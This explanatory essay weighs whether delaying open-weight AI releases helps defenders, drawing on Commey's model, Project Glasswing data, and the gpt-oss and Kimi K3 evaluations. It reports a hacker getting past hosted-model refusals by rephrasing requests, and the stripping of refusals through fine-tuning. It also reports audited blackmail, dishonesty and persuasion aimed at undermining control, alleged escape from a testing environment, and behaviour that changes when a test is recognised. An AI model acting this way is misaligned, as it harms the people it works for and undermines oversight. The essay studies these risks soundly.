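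The developer's own staff shouldn't hold the veto, however conscientious they are, because the company can gain from publishing an old model or from keeping it closed. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model for release. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

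Commey considers another combination, in which selected defenders get the model first and the developer publishes it on a set date, τ. The defenders gain a head start only if they finish putting their protections in place, at time T_P, before that date and before capable attackers get a comparable model some other way, at time T_S. The condition is T_P < min(T_S, τ).

Postponing publication helps these defenders only while the attackers have no substitute. A developer using this plan should therefore watch what others publish and reconsider the date if a substitute appears early. Commey's model also assumes that the developer can bind itself to the timing it announces. xAI missed its date for Grok 3, so defenders and users would have good reason to want that commitment in a contract or a law.

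## Does waiting help defenders more than attackers?

A model keeps its abilities while its developer withholds the weights. If it can find flaws in a bank's software in January, it can still find them in December, and by then people may have built tools that make it better at finding them. Publishing it later is safer only if something else has changed, such as the bank's software or what attackers can already get elsewhere.

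Attackers can use the waiting time too, by stealing the model, training their own on its answers or finding another developer's model. A small hospital that wants to check its own systems may have none of these options. Whether a delay makes people safer therefore depends on whether it holds back attackers more than defenders.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey built a mathematical model of this problem. It adds up the benefits and harms to society of four things a laboratory could do with an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence:

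- keep it on the laboratory's own servers, or admit only approved users
- give it to chosen defenders first and publish the weights later, on a set date
- publish the weights at once, with safeguards
- publish the weights at once, with hardly any safeguards

Three groups respond to the laboratory's choice. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunists use whatever is easy to get. Ordinary defenders are numerous and scattered, and they include the volunteers who maintain free software.

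While the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders find an adequate substitute at random times T_S and T_D, respectively. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding one stays the same from day to day, at yearly rates λ_S and λ_D. The average wait is then 1/λ years, which is about 13 months for attackers at the baseline rate of 0.95 and 17 months for defenders at 0.70. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and a foreign release, the rates for those routes add up.

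To compare the groups, Commey measures how much time each one has with the ability, and counts later years for less than earlier ones. With a discount rate of ρ per year, a group that gets its substitute at time T has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of use. The average over all the times at which the substitute might arrive is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group's discounted time with the ability rises with its λ, so under withholding, attackers have more of it than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, whereas each group would have 2.86 if the laboratory published at once. Withholding therefore cuts attackers' discounted time by 27% and defenders' by 33%.

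Publication helps most in whichever group is less likely to have a substitute already. After one year at the baseline rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers (e^(−0.95)) and 50% of ordinary defenders (e^(−0.70)) would still lack a substitute, so publication would help a larger share of defenders. But if attackers needed five years on average to get one and defenders needed eight months, publication after a year would help 82% of the attackers and only 22% of the defenders.

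The result follows almost directly from the assumption that attackers find substitutes faster, and Commey describes the mathematics as elementary. The result is still useful because people often defend withholding weights by saying it slows attackers, without asking how much it slows everyone else.

λ_S > λ_D isn't enough to justify publication, though. Opportunists have hardly any other way to get the ability, so publication gives them almost all of it. A model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but publication still adds more to the attackers' capability because the model is five times as useful to them.

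The inequality is also more plausible for some kinds of withholding than for others. When only selected companies may use a model, ordinary defenders have no direct access to it. But anyone could pay to use Muse Spark 1.2 while they waited for its weights. Most defenders therefore didn't need a substitute unless the provider's filters blocked their work, as happened to Hugging Face's security team in July 2026.

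### Will the defence be ready in time?

Commey's second policy, in which chosen defenders get the model first, is the closest to a delayed release. If the defenders finish their protection at a rate of μ per year and the laboratory publishes after τ years, their chance of a head start over both publication and the attackers' substitute is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The formula adds up, for every moment before publication, the chance that the defenders finish at that moment while the attackers still have nothing. The fraction at the front is the chance that the defenders would win if the laboratory never published, and the part in brackets accounts for the publication deadline.

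Commey's baseline value for μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. The table shows their chance of a head start at this and some other values of μ.

| Average time to build the defence | Average time until attackers have a substitute | Publication after 6 months | Publication after 12 months | No publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ_S = 0.95) | 60% | 70% | 72% |
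| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 4 months (λ_S = 3) | 43% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 13 months (λ_S = 0.95) | 18% | 26% | 34% |

In the first row, most of the benefit comes in the first six months, and waiting beyond a year adds almost nothing. A twelve-day wait, like Moonshot's with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would give defenders a chance of about 8%.

The second row is closer to present conditions, since four months is also Epoch AI's average for the gap between open and closed models. If attackers can download a substitute after about four months, even a permanent ban on publication would give defenders less than a 50% chance. Defenders would gain more by working faster. If they halved their average time to two and a half months, a six-month wait would give them a 61% chance.

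The percentages depend on assuming a constant rate, which allows some attackers to find a substitute in the first week. If the substitute always arrived after exactly four months, the chance in the second row would be 57% for any wait of four months or longer. The timing of real defences is also less random than the formula assumes, because writing, testing and installing a repair each take some time.

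The formula also covers only the chosen defenders and treats them as a single group. In the baseline, Commey assumes that they provide about half of the defensive coverage that open weights would. The formula leaves out failed repairs and the possibility that a chosen defender leaks the model. A 70% chance of a head start therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the world's computers would be safe.

### Which policy comes out best?

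To rank all four policies, Commey assigns a value to each input, such as the benefits of wide access, the harm opportunists do and the drawback of being unable to withdraw published weights. He then varies thirteen of these inputs together across 2,048 settings. In each setting, he also calculates the best length of wait for the defender-first policy.

| Policy | Score at baseline | Share of settings where it was best |
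|---|---|---|
| Chosen defenders first, weights later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Weights at once, with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Weights at once, with hardly any safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline setting, the best delay is 1.72 years, but it scores only 0.045 points higher than immediate publication with safeguards. Across all settings, the winning policy's median lead is five times as large.

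Commey warns against taking 1.72 years as advice. He allowed waits of up to two years, and 1.72 is close to that limit. He also chose the inputs to illustrate how the arguments interact, and didn't estimate them from data. The percentages in the table describe the settings he chose, so they don't mean that immediate publication with safeguards has a 43.6% chance of being right.

In his own checks, the results depended heavily on the range of inputs he allowed. Restricted access alone was the best policy in 7.7% of settings when he kept the inputs within narrow ranges. With wide ranges, it was best in 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for immediate publication with safeguards. He also assumes in every setting that wider access brings larger benefits. If that assumption is wrong, restriction would probably do better.

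The direction of the effects is more informative than the scores. Restricted access was best in 2.5% of settings when opportunists did little harm and in 38.2% when they did a great deal. Immediate publication with safeguards became more attractive as ordinary defenders got better at turning access into protection. Waiting did best between these extremes, where opportunists could do considerable harm but broad access was too valuable to give up permanently.

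Commey would tie publication to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a fixed delay. This proposal is close to Marks's protocol. Following it would require records that hardly anyone keeps, including records of how long attackers take to find substitutes and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

### Would a longer wait make defenders slower?

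Commey's formula assumes that defenders work at the same speed however long they have, but older research on the economics of software flaws suggests otherwise. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled an authority that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a software company that decides when to release the patch. They found that the company typically takes longer than is best for society, so the authority should shorten the secret period to hurry it up. Giving the company more time also doesn't always produce a better patch.

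A longer wait can hurt defenders if it leads them to work more slowly. At Commey's baseline, defenders with a six-month deadline have a 60% chance of a head start. If the laboratory gives them a year and they respond by working at half the speed, their chance falls to 51%. For software flaws, this supports Ngo's preference for a fixed deadline over Marks's open-ended wait.

Arora and colleagues also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature. That possibility usually justifies a shorter secret period. But it can make society as a whole worse off, because users who can protect themselves make things worse for those who can't.

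AI has made it less useful to keep a software flaw secret while the company fixes it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual 90 days of secrecy work if attackers don't already know about the flaw, if the company can patch it before attackers find it, and if users have time to install the patch before attackers use it to work out what the flaw was. AI models make it easier for several people to find the same flaw independently. They have also cut the time needed to turn a patch into an attack from days or weeks to hours.

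Landolt and colleagues study the release of the AI model itself as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working attack, or wait for the patch and compare the old program with the new one. In this game, giving both sides a better model on the same day speeds up both, but the attacker still has fewer steps, so the release doesn't help the defender and can make things worse. Giving the model to the defender first does help, because the attacker has to keep using the previous generation in the meantime.

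The game makes some strong assumptions. A panel of language models estimated how capable each side would be, and attackers always stay a generation behind during the defenders' head start. Commey's calculation allows attackers to find a substitute during that time, which is more realistic now that open models trail the frontier by only a few months.

The result still matters for delayed releases, because most have begun with a hosted service that anyone could buy. If attackers can use the hosted model as freely as defenders can, a year of hosted access gives defenders no lead. Defenders gain a lead only if the provider's filters and bans hold attackers back, or if the provider gives defenders a better version.

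The filters on hosted models may not hold attackers back much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used the hosted models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models that the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker rephrased the request. Uren points out that security work and crime can look the same to a provider that doesn't know the user's intentions.

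Uren concludes that nobody can keep dangerous models away from criminals, and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Anthropic's Mythos on their own computer. Preparing takes time, so even on Uren's view a delay could be useful if people use it to tighten security. UK AISI similarly treats the gap between closed and open models as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to act first.

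### What large companies did with a head start

Anthropic began the largest real test of this idea, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so they could fix their own software and open-source software. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and on 2 June it extended access to roughly 150 more organisations.

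Glasswing gave defenders what both Commey and Landolt and colleagues recommend, a period in which they had the model and most attackers didn't. That period lasted at most about five months for building complete attacks, until the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build them too. Glasswing isn't a delayed open-weight release, though, since Anthropic hasn't published the weights or promised to.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to having to take them on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also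 noted that almost none of the flaws reported in the update had been patched.

Better evidence came in November from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which used public records of about 177,000 software flaws to compare 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese ones before and after the launch. The Chinese companies are a useful comparison because Anthropic's rules had barred them from its models since September 2025, so none could join. They could use other AI models, but those were well behind Mythos at this work in independent tests.

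Relative to the Chinese companies, the Glasswing companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per company per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They also fixed the flaws people reported to them as quickly as before, so the extra discoveries don't seem to have overwhelmed them.

Mosk found no sign that publishing so many flaws helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese companies. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when the company disclosed it fell by about 70%. Mosk thinks defenders were finding flaws that attackers hadn't yet discovered.

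However, the number of exploited flaws didn't change. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but it doesn't show that attackers had fewer successes. The companies may have removed flaws that criminals would have found a year later with a better model. That would be a benefit of the head start, but it won't appear in the records from 2026.

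Other reasons for caution are that Anthropic chose the companies and that China has different rules about disclosing flaws. Mosk checked the result against large companies outside China, using data up to May, and found a similar fall in the share of flaws that attackers exploited. He couldn't observe whether users installed the patches, which protect them only once installed.

Mosk also found an effect on companies outside the programme. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, didn't get Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. The head start for large American companies therefore gave some others more attention from human experts, though that attention is unlikely to have made up for not having the model.

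### Why open-source projects fell behind

Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies and governments rely on, and they have struggled far more than the large companies. Anthropic used Mythos and its other models to search their code for flaws and began publishing a running count of the results. Coopersmith (2026) relayed the first figures in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, which had patched 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026).

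That is about 12% of the reported flaws after nearly seven months. Between the two dates, projects released just over three patches a day. At that rate, they would need almost four more years to patch the flaws Anthropic has already reported. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are wrong, some describe flaws that the maintainers don't think worth fixing, and Anthropic may miss patches that nobody announces. But its models have found almost 38,000 possible flaws in total, and Anthropic hasn't reported most of them yet.

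People's time limits how fast defenders can fix flaws. Anthropic wrote in its May update that a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. Somebody first has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer has to find time for it among many others. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that pay staff to repair their own code moved faster, and used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

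The security company VulnCheck gave a harsher assessment. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since early September. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that this is much lower than Anthropic's 629 because VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed public list, while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which a project has released a fix. Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 between early September and November. Cornelißen adds that neither company's count includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and quietly repaired in their own products.

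VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, as Cornelißen also notes, but some of its criticisms hold whichever total is used. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service as not being security flaws, and had confirmed only six, all of low severity. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Eighteen flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. A head start can therefore waste defenders' time if the model's owner sends them more reports than they can check.

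VulnCheck had also identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic's researchers or models found, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders reached these flaws first, which was the purpose of the programme.

These results fit Commey's emphasis on how quickly defenders can act and how many have access. Large companies had the staff to use the model immediately, and did so. Volunteers received lists of flaws but had too few people to repair them. A longer wait before publication would help them somewhat, but paying more people to check reports and write patches would help even without a delay. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to sort flaws found with AI and pass them to the right defenders. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures on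 whether the clearinghouse had sped up repairs.

### Biology may need years

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software, which can then fix it in every copy that gets updated. This gives software defenders an advantage that has no close equivalent in biology, because a model that can design a dangerous virus doesn't give its user a way to make everyone immune.

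In July 2026 Amodei published a statement for Anthropic replying to a letter from companies that supported open weights. The letter had asserted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely. He feared that a sufficiently capable model could quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defending against them would be a "multi-year operational task" at best. He compared that defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American government's emergency programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

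Amodei runs a company that sells access to closed models, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of open ones. He also presented this as a concern and wanted tests before release to settle it. Some biological defences could be ready sooner than a vaccine. For example, companies that make DNA could start screening all their orders within months, but this wouldn't stop someone who didn't need to order from them.

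If he is right about the time needed, a wait that suits software would be far too short for biology. If a defence takes two years on average and attackers find a substitute in 13 months, publishing after a year gives defenders only a 26% chance of a head start. Even if the laboratory never published, that chance would rise only to 34%.

Waiting could help defenders more if comparable models were hard to get elsewhere. If the defence still takes two years on average but attackers would need ten years to get a comparable model from another source, Commey's formula gives defenders a 38% chance of being ready first with a one-year delay and a 79% chance with a five-year delay. Five years is much longer than the twelve months xAI waited with Grok 2.5, and another laboratory could end the head start at any time by releasing a comparable model.

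## Does running a model as a hosted service show what it could do once downloaded?

During a delay, the developer can learn from months of hosted use what people want from the model and how it tends to fail. Hosted use reveals much less about what somebody could do with the weights, because a downloader can retrain the model, run it without filters and connect it to tools that didn't exist when the hosted service opened. The developer has to run separate tests to learn about those uses.

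### What customers can reveal

Hosted use is good at exposing faults the developer didn't think to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. If OpenAI had published the faulty version's weights, people could still be using it.

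Customers also greatly outnumber testers, so a hosted period lets far more people experiment while the provider can still withdraw the model.

Hosting a model also shows how many people want it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026) counted seven providers selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. From then on, Moonshot could monitor and ban only its own customers.

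An apparent absence of misuse on a hosted service is harder to interpret. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 conversations at random and finds no attempt to plan a cyberattack. It can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 (1 − 0.05^(1/10,000)). On a service with 100 million conversations, that still allows for about 30,000 attempts. This estimate also holds only if the provider recognises every attempt, and the hosted models flagged very few of those made by the hacker Uren described.

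Even an accurate misuse rate would describe only people willing to use a monitored service. Someone planning a serious crime may stay away, and a provider that bans a customer after one suspicious request doesn't learn what that person would have tried next. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes profiling likely attackers before publishing weights. This could help a developer consider people who never became its customers, though the developer would have to guess much of what they would do.

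When a filter on a hosted service blocks a request, the provider learns what the customer asked for but not whether the model could have done it.

Customers of an ordinary hosted service can't retrain the model. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a hospital could make its copy less safe by accident. A developer could look for such accidents by offering fine-tuning as a service before it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems* notes that a developer running this kind of trial would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then, it argues, have little incentive to disguise their data. This seems optimistic, since undisguised data could reveal their plans to a company that could call the police. The trial would probably reveal accidents and casual misuse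 better than serious plots.

### Why an old model can get better

People keep finding better ways to retrain and use a model after its weights are out. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before any company sold a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In February 2025, researchers released s1, a set of only 1,000 worked examples for teaching a model to reason in this way. No such recipe was public when Meta released the Llama weights, but anyone who had them and enough hardware could now turn them into a reasoning model cheaply.

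The s1 researchers tried their recipe on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and, combined with a simple method for making the model think longer, raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 27% to 57%. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites this work as evidence that modest changes can lift a model well above its advertised abilities, and adds that researchers don't yet fully understand this hidden potential in open-weight models. In April 2025 Nvidia published a reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1 405B itself, though that was a much bigger project.

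A tester could have measured Llama's abilities perfectly in July 2024 and still missed this. Six months of hosted use wouldn't have helped, because it would have ended just before s1 appeared.

The upgrade didn't matter much in practice, because DeepSeek had already published R1, an open reasoning model that was cheaper to run. Later improvements to an old model add risk only if they make it better at something harmful than the other models people can download. A new training recipe usually works on newer open models too, so the old model often stays behind them. But an old model may have a skill that the newer ones lack, as might be the case with Fable 5 and hacking.

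Better tools can also make up for gaps in a model's training. *Open Technical Problems* describes a model whose developers left material on biological threats out of its training data. It could still answer questions on the subject when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or scientific paper.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, a move that AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked to growing fears of AI-powered attacks. Twelve days of hosted use might show whether customers found the model weak at hacking, but not whether it would stay weak after somebody retrained it on the missing material.

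Evidence is mixed on whether removing hazardous material from training data keeps a model from having or regaining that knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which removing biohazard material from the original training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied later in training did. But OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss and found no clear effect on the model's knowledge of biology. Hacking knowledge may be harder to remove than biology knowledge because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming and cyber defence.

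Marks's worry about combining an old model with a newer one is even harder to test for. Suppose Mesa publishes camelidAI, and a stronger closed model comes out a few months later. Someone might use the new model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a harmful task, and a copy of camelidAI that no longer refuses anything for the rest. Mesa's testers couldn't have tried this combination before publication because the newer model didn't exist yet.

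One of Marks's readers thought that better fine-tuning, training data and tools might let GPT-4 make a lot of money from online crime. The reader found it hard to be more than 99% sure that no such sudden improvement would happen, but suggested that society might accept a risk of perhaps 1–5% because other threats were probably larger. A risk of that size is easier to accept if a model might help with online fraud than if it might help someone start a pandemic.

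The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Re* (2024), a letter to a US government agency, argued that nobody can rule out a dangerous ability even after training a model, because people will invent new ways to improve it. If a developer had to rule out every future improvement, it could never publish any weights. A more practical test would be whether the model stays within acceptable limits after improvements a capable attacker could make now, with some allowance for later ones.

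### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-documented attempt at such a test. In July 2025 it postponed the release of gpt-oss for further safety work. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then complied with almost all of them and did about as well as before on general tests. Next they trained one version further in biology, including practice in using a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles like those in hacking competitions.

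OpenAI compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and of its closed model o3. It had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to find out whether an attacker could bring the model up to High capability and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

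The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat OpenAI's human-expert benchmark of about 20%. A provider that saw only the refusals could not have known how well the model could do.

Even so, the retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the best of the open models at biology, though on most tests an existing open model already came close to the unmodified gpt-oss.

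The model's hacking scores hardly changed. It solved slightly more professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 did at least as well on every test. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

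OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss in August.

The hacking result may now be more out of date than the biology one. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more hacking practice did little, because the model had already had a great deal of general training. But most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It mismanaged its time, misused its tools or gave up on good ideas too soon. Better software around the model, or a new way of training it to work on long tasks, could reduce these weaknesses.

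Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's limits. Their specialist training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. These weaknesses could have led them to underestimate the total risk. But they probably overestimated the marginal risk, meaning the danger gpt-oss adds beyond its open rivals, because they compared their retrained model with ordinary versions of those rivals.

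Other people soon removed the refusals too, and Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release. The Singapore Consensus describes tests with malicious fine-tuning as necessary for judging the worst an open-weight model could do. Yet the August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems* identified no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests before release.

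OpenAI did all this before offering gpt-oss to anyone. A developer can run such a test without customers if it has the time, computing power and expertise.

### Kimi K3 before and after publication

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still its only host. They published their joint assessment on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights came out. K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. On the Chrome browser test, which gave credit for partial progress, it scored 32%. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder.

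K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Publishing the weights could therefore remove little protection against hacking beyond Moonshot's ability to ban an attacker from its service.

The institutes rightly called the assessment preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from the 41 browser flaws alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps of the simulated attack on a company network take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so completing half the steps, as K3 did on average, doesn't mean doing half the work. The institutes didn't cover biology.

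They also couldn't test what K3 might do after retraining. That matters more if, as The Decoder suggested, K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on other models' answers. If K3 had the general ability but had been trained on too few examples of hacking, an attacker might be able to supply more. More examples would probably help less if K3 couldn't plan a long attack.

Four days would have been very little time to act on the results, and Moonshot had already announced the release date for the weights. UK AISI said it would test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were out, but it doesn't appear to have published those results by early December.

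*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) offers the best comparison of the hosted and published versions. Ajay Agarwal, an independent auditor, gave both versions the same tests in August. Moonshot's own service ran with its filter and the model's reasoning switched on, while the published weights ran on another company's servers with no filter and the reasoning switched off.

| What Agarwal measured | Moonshot's service | Published weights |
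|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refusals of unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure | 94% | 51% |
| Attempts at persuasion aimed at undermining control | 7% | 95% |

The first row shows that hosted evidence can mislead. Someone testing K3 through Moonshot's service might have concluded that the model was far too cautious, because the filter returned blank answers to most harmless requests. The model itself refused few of them.

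The other differences are harder to interpret because two things changed at once. Switching off the reasoning may have made K3 less honest or more likely to blackmail, whether or not there was a filter. Agarwal acknowledges this and warns against relying on a single figure for a model like K3. A third test, using the published weights with the reasoning on, would have helped separate the causes. He also tested K3 only in single exchanges, without tools or retraining, so even his higher figures don't show the worst it could do.

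Other tests since publication have also used K3 largely as Moonshot released it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a rival open model, gives K3 a score of 0.975 for safety over several turns of conversation, slightly higher than its own model's score. On 7 August, eleven days after the weights became public, the Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that, according to an American security firm, K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment.

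Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested K3 on hazardous tasks, both as a chatbot discussing imagined situations and as the controller of a simulated robot. K3's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 24% of the chatbot trials and 9% of the robot trials, or 13% overall. Agarwal found much higher rates in his scenarios, which came from a well-known published test. K3 named the test in 42 of the 100 records he checked by hand.

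Hosting a model lets the provider see how it behaves outside tests. If the model behaves well in evaluations but badly with customers, the provider may notice before publishing the weights.

### What a developer could test during the wait

The most useful first step is to retrain a private copy of the model for each dangerous ability and measure how capable it becomes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Hosted use can help the developer choose which abilities to test. For example, if customers keep asking for help with a kind of attack that the testers hadn't considered, the developer can add it to the tests. The developer should also turn off its own filters for the testers, so that they measure the model itself.

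This would be expensive for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which has more than twenty times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model. Tse and colleagues point out that the expense also limits attackers, so at the frontier the danger from retraining comes mainly from well-funded groups. But s1 showed that the developer can't count on the cost staying high after publication.

Outside evaluators should get the same access before the developer promises a release date, and have weeks to use it. With that access and time, the British and American institutes could have fine-tuned K3, tested its knowledge of biology and repeated the results that rested on a single benchmark. Moonshot would have had to give them the weights or run the fine-tuning for them.

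Shortly before publication, the developer should repeat the tests with the best training recipes, tools and hosted models that have appeared in the meantime. A long delay is most valuable here, because a developer that has waited a year can measure how much newer tools improve its unchanged weights, which it couldn't have known when the model was new.

Suppose a retrained model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks when the hosted service opens. A year later, with newer tools and a better recipe, the same weights solve 45%. The developer has decided that 55% would be too dangerous to publish, so the model passes. But another year of similar progress would take it to 60%, and by then nobody could withdraw the published weights. Tse and colleagues argue that limits for open-weight models should be stricter because the developer loses control, and the 15-point gain measured during the hosted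 year gives some idea of how much stricter.

Running a model as a hosted service is only a rough guide to what it could do once downloaded, because progress may speed up or slow down, and a new technique can appear suddenly. The developer still won't know which future model somebody will combine with the old one, or what the people who avoided the hosted service will do with a private copy.

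## What can one developer's delay achieve when rivals publish at once?

A developer that withholds its weights can't stop another developer from publishing an equally good model. Suppose a company launches a hosted model in January and plans to publish its weights a year later. In May, a rival publishes the weights of a model that does everything just as well. Anyone who wants an unmonitored copy can then download the rival's, so the company's twelve-month delay makes a difference for only the first four months.

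In early 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If the gap stays there, the leading closed developer adds little safety by waiting twelve months instead of four, because others will have published comparable models after about four. The first four months still matter, because publishing at launch would give attackers the model's capabilities that much sooner. A developer whose model is no better than existing open models adds no safety by waiting.

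### When the rival's model isn't a full substitute

This argument holds only if the two models are interchangeable, and real models aren't. Kimi K3, for example, ranked close to the best closed models overall but was far behind them at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser. If the developer of one of those closed models had published its weights because K3 was out, attackers would have gained a skill they couldn't previously download. A delay keeps each dangerous skill out of attackers' reach until an open model matches the closed one at that skill.

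The rival's model may also be too large for most people to run. Commey notes that being able to download K3 is still far from being able to use it for anyone without the specialised chips it needs. Meta's Muse Spark Open is weaker but needs far less hardware. Meta's release probably added more than Moonshot's had for someone who wanted to avoid supervision and could run only the smaller model.

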